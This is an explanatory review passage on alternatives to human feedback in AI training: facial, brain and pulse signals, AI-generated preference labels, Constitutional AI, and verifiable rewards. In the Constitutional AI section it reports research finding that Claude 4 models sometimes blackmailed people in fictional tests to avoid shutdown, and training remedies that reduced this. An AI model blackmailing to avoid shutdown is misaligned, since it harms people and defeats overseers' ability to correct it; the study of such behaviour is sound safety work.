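In a separate programming experiment, the same researchers did train a model on something like direction. They built simulated users from records of real programmers working with coding agents. These simulated users clarified their requests and reported faults over several turns. A small model trained on the resulting conversations solved 43.2% of multi-turn problems, up from 23.0%. The model reached 36.7% when trained on the same problems without conversation. Replacing the simulated users with a single fixed prompt lowered the average over three tests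 from 34.0 to 32.0, so the records of real people account for about two points. Building the training conversations without the program that checked solutions lowered the score by nine points.

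## Training on facial expressions and brain signals

People give implicit feedback, such as a frown at a stuck robot vacuum, without any labelling work. Deliberate feedback is tiring. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) found that museum visitors who trained a game character with key presses soon pressed the keys far less often. Training on involuntary reactions has improved sketches, simulated robots and simulated driving compared with using no human signal. Few experiments have compared such reactions with deliberate feedback, but in Li and colleagues' study the key presses worked better.

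### From a reaction to a reward

Turning a reaction into a training signal takes four steps, and each adds noise:

1. A sensor records the person. Talking, chewing gum or covering the face can spoil the recording.
2. A classifier decodes the recording, for example into the probability that the person has just seen a mistake. One expression can have several meanings, since people also smile when they are frustrated.
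3. The program works out which action the person was reacting to. A reaction can come seconds late, or early if the person sees a mistake coming.
4. The program converts the result into a reward and usually adds it to a task reward. If the weight is too small, the reaction has little effect, and if it is too large, decoding errors dominate.

Suppose the reward is +1 for decoded approval and -1 for decoded disapproval. If the decoder is right 75% of the time, the average reward for a good action is 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5. At 66% accuracy the average is only 0.32, and the system needs about three times as many reactions to tell good actions from bad ones with the same confidence. As with ratings, extra data makes up only for random errors.

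For the third step, TAMER, the button-press method described earlier, divides credit for each reaction among several recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the person was reacting to it, given how long people take to respond. If actions last half a second and delays fall evenly between 0.25 and 1.25 seconds, the latest action gets a quarter of the credit, the one before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter. Facial reactions are harder to match to actions. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that these reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it.

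### Sketches that make people smile

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a program that starts from a list of 128 random numbers and draws cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things stroke by stroke. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches in front of a camera. Ratings correlated positively with expressions of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (-0.58) and sadness (-0.41).

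The team then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches and measured each expression against that person's average. One network learned to predict the expressions from the 128 numbers. A second learned to alter the numbers so that the first would predict more contentment and amusement and less concentration and sadness. The team left Sketch RNN unchanged and had it draw from the altered numbers.

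Two double-blind tests compared the tuned and original versions. In one, a camera recorded 76 people's reactions to 536 sketches. All four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement (t = 2.31, p ≈ 0.02) and sadness (t = -2.01, p ≈ 0.045) were statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because neither p-value is below 0.0125, the threshold under a strict correction for testing four expressions.

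The other test is more convincing. People chose between pairs of sketches, and picked the tuned version's sketch 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, a win rate of 61.6%. Only 79 people made these choices, about 58 each, so the published p-value of less than 0.0001 overstates how certain the result is. But even if the correlation between each person's choices were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 54% to 69%. The viewers stated their preferences directly, so this result doesn't depend on reading their faces correctly.

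The training data was noisy. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces, which the app displayed on screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder as they saw more sketches. These reactions probably weakened the training signal, but they are unlikely to explain the preference result, because the viewers did not know which version had drawn each sketch.

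However, the original Sketch RNN had received no feedback of any kind, so the experiment can't show whether faces work better than button presses. The same 28 people could have rated the same 334 sketches by pressing a button to test this. It would also have been useful to test an automated filter for unrecognisable drawings. The original program often drew rhinoceroses that were little more than scribbles, so a filter might have produced some of the same improvement.

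### Faces instead of buttons

Li and colleagues recruited 561 visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam to train a character in a version of Super Mario, and kept the data from 498. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would train the character along with their key presses, though only the key presses did. Some also saw a leaderboard of their friends' and relatives' scores.

Afterwards, a network classified each key press as positive or negative from two seconds of video around it. Its accuracy was 66% for visitors with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70% with the instruction, 73% with the leaderboard and 78% with both. Random guessing would give about 50%. People exaggerated their expressions when they thought the character could see them, so the most natural reactions were the hardest to decode.

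The team then trained new characters on the recorded games, replacing each key press with the network's guess. In the group with 78% accuracy, the character reached a score of about 10. It reached about 20 when it learned from the actual key presses, simplified to positive or negative. In the other groups, characters trained on the guesses did only slightly better than with random feedback.

Even this test made learning from faces somewhat easier, because the network read them only when a visitor had pressed a key, so the keys still determined when feedback arrived. The new characters also learned from games that the key-trained characters had played, so nobody reacted to the new characters' own mistakes. A live test might give quite different results.

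### Watching a taxi lose money

Cui and colleagues studied people who, unlike Li and colleagues' visitors, were not trying to teach. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned them $6 for each passenger and lost them $1 for each roadblock and $5 for each parked car it hit. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded. A network then learned to predict from face and head movements which of the three events had just occurred.

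Nods tended to follow good events and frowns tended to follow bad ones, but smiles were not clearly linked to either. A system that treated every smile as approval, as some earlier ones did, would have learned little from these viewers. People also had trouble reading the faces. When six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the objects by value, only one clearly did better than chance.

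In a live test, the taxi was not programmed with which object had which value, which left six possible rankings. It used each reaction to update their probabilities. With so few possibilities, weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose the taxi hits an object of unknown value, and the network rates the viewer's reaction as 2.5 times as likely to mean +6 as -5. After five such reactions, the odds of +6 against -5 are nearly 98 to 1, assuming the errors are independent.

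Ten new people, unpaid friends of the researchers, watched at home during the pandemic, and in nine sessions the taxi earned more than a random policy would. But a random policy is easy to beat, and choosing among six rankings is far easier than learning a task from scratch. The decoder did transfer to some extent. Its ranking of eight robot-arm clips, based on reactions from 14 of the original viewers, had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034).

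### The brain's response to errors

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain's electrical activity. When people notice an error, the voltage typically dips after about 80 milliseconds and then rises between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Researchers call this pattern an error-related potential. It can occur both when people make a mistake and when they see a machine make one, so it could serve as a training signal.

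In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used live brain signals to train a robot. Seven people used hand gestures to direct a simulated robot, and seven directed a real one. The robot started with no knowledge of the gestures and had to learn which of three movements each gesture meant. Its only reward was based on whether the decoder detected an error response in the person's brain signals, and it learned the correct matches. This is good evidence that a live brain signal can train a robot on a small problem. The experiment didn't compare the brain signal with a button press, though a button would have been an easy way to report a wrong movement.

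The decoder's accuracy was about 90%, averaged over errors and correct movements. Even at that accuracy, many of its alarms can be false when errors are rare. In the recordings that trained the decoder, 11% of the robot's movements were errors. At that rate, 1,000 movements include 110 errors, of which the decoder catches 99. It also raises a false alarm on 89 of the 890 correct movements, so nearly half of its alarms are false, and that share grows as the robot makes fewer errors.

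Decoders in other experiments have been less accurate. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies with average accuracies between 54% and 87%. Mental workload and boredom both weakened the brain's response to errors, which is a problem for a method meant to work while people do other things.

Recording the signal can also be slow. For *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals* (2018), 12 people each wore 128 electrodes in a shielded chamber and watched at least 800 clips of robots lifting or dropping a ball. Each clip and the pause before it took nine seconds, so the recording took at least two hours per person.

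### Recorded brains and simulated robots

Two 2025 experiments used a public EEG dataset from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. Decoders trained on these recordings supplied part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that none of the 12 people saw. The arm had to move an object past obstacles.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) compared three rewards for training a robot arm. Late in training, the arm's success rate was 0% with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, 39% with the EEG signal added, and 54% when a hand-written formula rewarded staying close to an ideal path.

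Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, then varied the weight of the signal:

```
reward = task reward + α × (0.5 - p)
```

Here p is the decoded probability that the person saw an error, and α is the weight. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the signal subtracts 0.09. These were the results:

| Weight (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
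|---|---|---|
| No EEG signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The best weight raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the heaviest lowered it by 8. The paper concludes that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, yet collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

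The 15-point gain is probably too high, because it comes from picking the best of five weights after seeing the results. Even if all five had the same true success rate, the highest observed rate would exceed it by about 1.16 standard errors on average. The paper doesn't report how many runs each success rate is based on. With five runs per weight, picking the best would add about 21 points by luck, more than the whole reported gain. With 60 runs, it would add about 6. The average success rate across all five weights is 28%, which is 6 points above the arm with no EEG signal.

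A fair test would choose the weight in one set of runs and measure success in another. Kim, Shin and Jang tried the 0.3 weight with each of the 12 people's decoders, and learning was faster for nearly all of them, but they present these results as learning curves, without success rates. In the earlier experiment, which used a slightly different reward formula, the heaviest weight, 0.7, worked best, so a team can't assume that the best weight for one task will be the best for another.

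A more basic problem with both experiments is that the papers don't explain how a recording was matched to what the simulated arm had just done. They describe only feeding the recordings to the decoder in sequence. If a program selected error recordings whenever the arm did badly, it already had a way to tell which behaviour was bad. If nothing linked the recordings to the arm's behaviour, they contained no information about it. Either way, the results provide little evidence about what a person watching the arm would have contributed.

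### Slower signals from blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. Movement disrupts it less than it disrupts EEG, but the signal lags by five to seven seconds, during which a robot may take many actions.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two video games. Decoders distinguished good from bad behaviour with an average F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 67%. The score fell to 46% when they had to distinguish three levels of quality. Decoders trained on some people worked poorly on others, though a small sample of the new person's data helped. The study did not use the signal to train robots or game-playing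 systems.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (July 2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a block. They tried the decoder's output in several parts of the learning algorithm. Using it to adjust the predicted future score of each action clearly sped up learning. Using it to choose which past experiences to study helped a little. Adding it to the reward, as the EEG experiments did, made almost no difference.

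When the team randomly flipped more of the decoder's outputs, the improvement shrank, so the content of the outputs mattered. But the decoder had learned to predict labels that a program calculated by comparing the robot's actions with near-optimal ones. The same program could have given the robot those labels directly, without the decoder's mistakes. As the researchers acknowledge, the labels may also differ from what the person watching thought, and they did not compare fNIRS with other kinds of human feedback.

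### A driver's pulse

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, did compare a bodily signal with an automated substitute. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are frightened, the body diverts blood from the fingers and the pulse wave shrinks, often before a crash. A network learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view ahead. It could then reward a self-driving car for staying in situations where a driver would be calm, with no one watching:

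```
reward = λ × task reward + (1 - λ) × predicted pulse size
```

The team tested three tasks (driving fast, travelling far and reaching a goal), with ten runs for each setting. A mixture of the two rewards worked better than either alone, and λ = 0.25 gave a good balance. With too little task reward, the car stayed safe by barely moving. The car learned to avoid crashes sooner when training started with only the pulse reward and then phased it out.

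McDuff and Kapoor tested an automated substitute for the predicted pulse, a formula that rewarded distance from the walls. On the speed task, the car trained with the pulse reward earned more task reward and drove for longer before crashing than the car trained with the formula. They suggest that the network had also learned to recognise other dangers, such as taking a turn too fast.

This is better evidence for a human signal than a comparison with no signal, but the formula was simple. The team chose λ = 0.25 because it suited the pulse reward, and did not report trying other weights for the formula. A formula that also penalised fast turns might have done as well as the pulse. The main results used a network trained on one driver, who found the task very stressful, though the other drivers' networks gave similar results.

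## Replacing human labels with labels from AI

A language model can compare two answers for a cent or two, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more. In most direct tests, AI labels have matched or beaten ordinary crowdworkers' labels. In one experiment, careful human checking with written guidance and research tools did much better than AI checking, but that experiment tested reward models and did not train any policies.

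### The same pairs, labelled twice

The cleanest test keeps the prompts and answers the same and changes only whether a human or an AI picks the better answer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran this test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using existing human choices between Reddit summaries and between replies in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations.

The AI labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023. For each pair of summaries, it read instructions much like those given to human raters, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a probability to "1" and to "2". To reduce position bias, the team asked twice with the order reversed and averaged the two results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human ones, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. People ranked the finished models' answers without ties:

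| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF against RLHF, adjusted for length | 47% | 50% |

For harmlessness, raters judged 64% of the SFT model's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF model's and 88% of the RLAIF model's. Raters did not consider whether the replies were useful, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The human labels were also a weak baseline, since they came from the crowdworkers who agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

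A tie means little if the test can't distinguish good labels from bad ones. Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller no larger than the model in training. It agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. Yet after adjusting for length, the models trained on each labeller's labels both beat SFT 59% of the time. Better labels did help in another comparison, which used two prompts for PaLM 2 Large that produced 76.1% and 78.0% agreement with people. Raters preferred the model trained on the second set 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

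The measurements were also noisy. RLHF's length-adjusted win rate over SFT was 61% in one round of ratings and 67% in another. AI labels were close to human labels on summaries and helpfulness, but the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

Reward-model accuracy was again a poor predictor of how good the finished models were. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. On helpfulness the gap was wider, at 76.0% compared with 67.8%, yet the resulting models were about equally good.

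The labeller doesn't have to be more capable than the model it trains. In one version of the helpfulness experiment, a model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. After training, it beat its original version 66% of the time, and since there was no stronger labeller, the improvement could not have come from copying one.

### The same money

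Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, although they estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared equal budgets instead. It priced a human preference pair at $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers for an earlier dataset. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries.

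| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not run | not run |

The synthetic data contained no new human work. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote a message or a Reddit-style post in the voice of a random character, then wrote two answers to it. Another model, Qwen-3-32B, voted on each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority vote became the label. The voting accounted for more than 98% of the cost.

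The team trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against the answers that people had preferred in the original dataset.

Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where the team tested both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, more data added little or did harm. The helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

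Models improved more slowly with human data. On helpfulness, training on $13,000 of the best human dataset beat the highest synthetic result for two of the three models. The team tested nothing between $1,000 and $13,000 on that task, so human data may have matched synthetic data at a much lower price. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates were 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarise before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 examples and took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover.

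This is strong evidence that a small team with $500 should start with synthetic data, but much weaker evidence about who gives better labels, because the two arms also differed in their prompts and answers. SFT on the older human datasets trains a model to copy answers from models of 2020 to 2022. The synthetic answers came from a model that other researchers had already trained on about a million examples, and the budget didn't include the cost of that training. Paying people to label the synthetic pairs would have separated the value of the labels from the value of the answers.

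The budget also covered only the data, not the computing time for training. With a $1,000 budget, the synthetic helpfulness arm trained on about 127 times as many pairs as the human arm, so it used far more computing time.

The use of an LLM judge is another limitation, though the researchers checked it against their own judgments. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so that check is weak evidence of the judge's reliability. The judge was not one of the models that produced the synthetic data, which reduces the risk of self-preference. A bias toward longer answers is also unlikely to explain the results, since the models trained on synthetic data gave shorter answers on average than those trained on human data.

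The human datasets differed greatly. HelpSteer3, a 2025 collection in which annotators followed explicit guidelines, worked best for helpfulness. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset left every model worse than before training. Its preference labels come from Reddit scores, and a joke can outscore a useful answer there. Filtering by topic and score did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues had also tried this dataset and found no meaningful improvement from either its human labels or AI labels after adjusting for length.

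### What careful people add

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI, found a much larger benefit from human work. The researchers started with preference pairs from public datasets, many labelled by language models. They had people or AI judges check the pairs, trained a reward model on those that passed, and measured its average score on reward-model benchmarks.

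| Experiment | Who checked the pairs | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| People or AI | AI judges alone | +0.1 |
| People or AI | People | +2.3 |
| Kinds of human checking | People who saw only the conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Kinds of human checking | The same, with notes and guidelines for each pair | +1.1 |
| Kinds of human checking | The same, with search engines, AI assistants and other tools | +3.2 |

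The "human" labels in the last row came from people working with AI under a strict procedure, so the 3.2 points measure what the two achieved together. A language model first drafted notes on the type of task, how objective the choice was and what a good answer needed. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine, and had a language model run any code to see whether it worked. They could also consult leading chatbots and models that specialised in subjects such as mathematics. Liu and colleagues did not let them rely entirely on a model and held them responsible for the final choice.

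Checking by people without this help produced a gain of only 0.4 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because each kind of checking used a different sample of pairs, and reward models trained on the three samples before checking already differed by up to 0.6 points. That difference is too small to explain the 3.2-point gain.

The annotators researched each answer's claims as well as expressing a preference. The AI-only arm combined repeated votes from several models but did no equivalent research. An AI judge that searched for facts and ran code before voting would be a fairer comparison and might close much of the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that a person has to make the final choice.

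Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy for each row of the table, so nobody knows how much the extra three points would improve a chatbot.

In the full method, people helped build a first collection of about a million pairs. Models trained or guided by its labels then sorted through tens of millions more without further human work. The reward model scored 0.9 points higher when AI judges saw similar pairs that people had already labelled than with AI judges alone. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding checked pairs did.

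### Dividing the work

Simple mixtures of human and AI labels have done badly. Lee and colleagues trained a summariser on both, and it beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of summary comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

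Dividing a budget by percentage is awkward when the prices are so different. With $13,000, 1% buys about 12,700 synthetic helpfulness pairs, while the other 99% buys 9,900 human ones. These mixtures were also not designed to send people the pairs where human labels would help most.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, developed a method called HyPER to do that. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a summary of the project, explains how it works:

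1. People and GPT-4 both label the same pairs, of which there are more than 10,000.
2. The researchers build datasets that take some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4, and train a reward model on each.
3. A regression learns to predict a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled, such as those with long prompts or similar answers.
4. The program uses the regression to compare many other ways of dividing the pairs, and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

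Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on human or AI labels alone. On the original pairs, the mixture needed human labels for only about 37% of the data to beat the fully human dataset. The regression had learned to predict RewardBench scores, which partly explains the gain on that test. On other benchmarks, in which the reward model had to pick the best of several answers, the gain was 2–3%. The method also worked on datasets and models that the team had not used to build it.

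Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that GPT-4 could already handle the simple prompts, and that the most complex ones were at least as hard for the crowdworkers as for the model. For example, a human label may add little when the prompt asks for a synonym or for a proof that the labeller cannot follow, but may help more when it asks for a trip plan that meets several constraints. The best way to divide prompts between people and a model depends on the abilities of both, so a team with a stronger model or expert annotators would need to measure it again.

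Another way to combine the labels is to correct the AI's systematic errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels alongside a larger set of AI labels and reports better results than simply pooling the two.

### Training from written principles

AI labels let a developer change the standard for a good answer without hiring labellers again. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for developing Constitutional AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used the method to train a harmless assistant from about ten written principles.

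Constitutional AI started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful. The model answered requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, criticised its answers according to a principle, and rewrote them. After supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, the model produced pairs of replies, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, using these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

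Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But both the source of the labels and the definition of a good answer had changed. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, while the new method aimed for an assistant that would explain its objections. The people who judged the new assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. New human labels collected under the same instructions might have produced a similar improvement. The experiment shows that AI can apply a written standard well enough to replace tens of thousands of human harmlessness labels, but it didn't test whether AI applies that standard better than people would.

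More recent safety training extends this approach from labels to whole examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. It concluded that the main cause was that most of the safety training was standard RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

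They tested remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials:

| Training data, written by AI | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data was the most efficient, working as well as the larger set of examples with about 1/28 as much text. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

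The closest comparison with human feedback was a test of two ways to filter the 10,000 examples. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked worse than filtering with an LLM judge given specific instructions. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model had not learned what good behaviour looked like in this setting. New human labels on similar situations might have fixed that. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model on advice written or rated by people, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

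Anthropic reports similar results for Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model the written principles before fine-tuning it on example conversations. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. With an alternative method, which fine-tuned the models on conversations with written reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. Both methods use written principles, so comparing them doesn't show how much human labels would have added.

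People still influence all of this training through the principles, though these are no longer entirely human work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes:

| Experiment | What differed between the arms | Outcome measured | Result |
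|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Labels | People's judgements of trained models | About equal, with AI ahead on harmlessness |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Labels, prompts, answers and amount of data | An LLM judge's view of trained models | AI ahead at equal cost |
| Liu and colleagues | Who checked existing pairs, and with what help | Reward-model benchmarks | People ahead, mainly with tools |
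| Miranda and colleagues | Share and choice of pairs labelled by people | Reward-model benchmarks | A chosen mixture ahead |

Price explains much of the difference. With equal numbers of labels, human and AI labels did about equally well on two of Google's tasks. But the same money buys many more AI labels, and the price gap has grown. In 2023, Google estimated that human labels cost 11 times as much as AI labels. In the 2026 experiment, a human-labelled pair cost about 127 times as much as an AI-labelled pair for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summaries, even though each AI label combined 32 votes.

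As with the mistakes that human raters share, extra labels don't correct an AI labeller's systematic errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. Suppose an AI labeller is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but on only 20% of pairs in which the more polished answer contains an error, and that one pair in ten is of this kind. Its overall accuracy is:

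```
0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83
```

A group of people who are right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair is less accurate overall than the AI, and a small set of their labels would be less useful. But with enough labels, a reward model can learn which answer the labelers usually prefer in each kind of pair. A model trained on the human labels then learns to choose correctly on both kinds, whereas training on the AI labels makes it prefer polished errors.

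This fits the slow but continuing gains from human data in the budget experiment and the early plateau of synthetic data. But the plateau could also have arisen because a single small model wrote all the synthetic answers, and further answers may have added little new information. Real human errors are also less random than those in the example, since people share a preference for long and confident answers. An AI labeller with different biases might do better, and people with guidelines and time to check facts would make fewer of these errors.

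The task matters for the same reason. Recognising a clear summary requires little research, and both crowdworkers and models from 2023 did it reasonably well. Judging a technical answer may require searching for information or testing code, and Skywork's annotators did much better once they had tools to do so. A team could give an AI labeller the same tools, so the advantage comes more from careful checking than from the labeller being human.

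### Human feedback inside the AI labellers

Many AI labellers have already learned from human feedback. If GPT-4 matches a crowdworker partly because OpenAI trained it on thousands of crowdworkers' choices, the match shows only that the system being trained didn't need new human labels. That system might still have been worse if nobody had ever collected any.

The objection applies to Constitutional AI, which began with a model trained by RLHF. It probably applies less to Google's experiment, because PaLM 2 had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. The strongest test would use a labeller that had only been pretrained.

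Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ran such a test. Their method asks a pretrained model to find a set of labels that make sense together. It gives each possible set a score:

```
score = α × (how well each label can be predicted from the others)
        - (number of contradictions)
```

Here α sets the balance between the two parts. For example, the labels "honesty is less harmful than lying" and "writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on its tests" support each other, because both fit the model's idea of harm. Labelling answer A better than B and B better than A is a contradiction. The program starts with a few random labels, adds one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if it raises the score. It can also correct earlier labels.

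The team compared three sources of labels for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on each set and tested it against the majority choice of four people:

| Source of the training labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained on human feedback | 65.2% |
| One person per pair | 65.5% |
| The pretrained Llama model itself | 68.0% |

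The human feedback GPT-4o had inherited gave it no advantage here. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may even have limited GPT-4o to the quality of the human labels it had learned from. But the differences are small. With 933 test pairs, each score has a 95% margin of about 3 points from sampling error alone. Using the same pairs for all three scores makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

They also tried the method on a commercial scale. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs, and the team used the labels to build a reward model and train an assistant. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the result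 does not show which assistant people would prefer.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI labels work only because of earlier human ratings. Human input remains in the pretraining text, which contains a vast amount of writing about honesty, harm and good advice. People also wrote the instruction to choose the answer that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The model needed no examples of those qualities because it had already learned what people mean by them.

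The pretrained model did not know an arbitrary personal taste. In one test, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only to judge which of two poems was better. Its labels matched that reader's preferences no better than random guesses. A company whose customers have equally unpredictable tastes has to ask them what they prefer.

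## Replacing human judgement with automatic checks and rubrics

If a program can verify the answer to a task, a system can train on that task without labels from people or from an AI. Programs have learned to play Go and solve competition mathematics this way, which is strong evidence that human examples and ratings are sometimes unnecessary. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, so developers increasingly use rubrics that one language model writes and another applies. The evidence that people are unnecessary is weaker for these requests.

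### Go without human games

The early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by imitating thousands of human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a successor that started with random moves and played only against itself. Its training repeats a loop:

1. A network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and picks a better move than the network would alone.
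3. The rules of Go settle who won the game. The network then trains to predict the search program's moves and the winner, and the next games start from the improved network.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That match doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because the new program had a different network design and no hand-made features. But after 40 days it also beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version that had started from human games, by 89 to 11. When DeepMind trained a version of the new program on human games, that version learned faster at first but ended up weaker than the one trained without them.

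Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can play millions of games in a few days, and every game ends with an exact result. In StarCraft II, by contrast, AlphaStar played very badly when it was trained without human games on a limited training budget.

### Reasoning from answer checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in *Nature* that September, applied a similar idea to a language model. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped SFT and gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but didn't specify how it should reason.

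For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded those with the right final answer, or with code that passed its tests, and gave a further reward for the correct format. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compared the solutions with one another:

```
advantage = (reward - average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16
```

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.58. Training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

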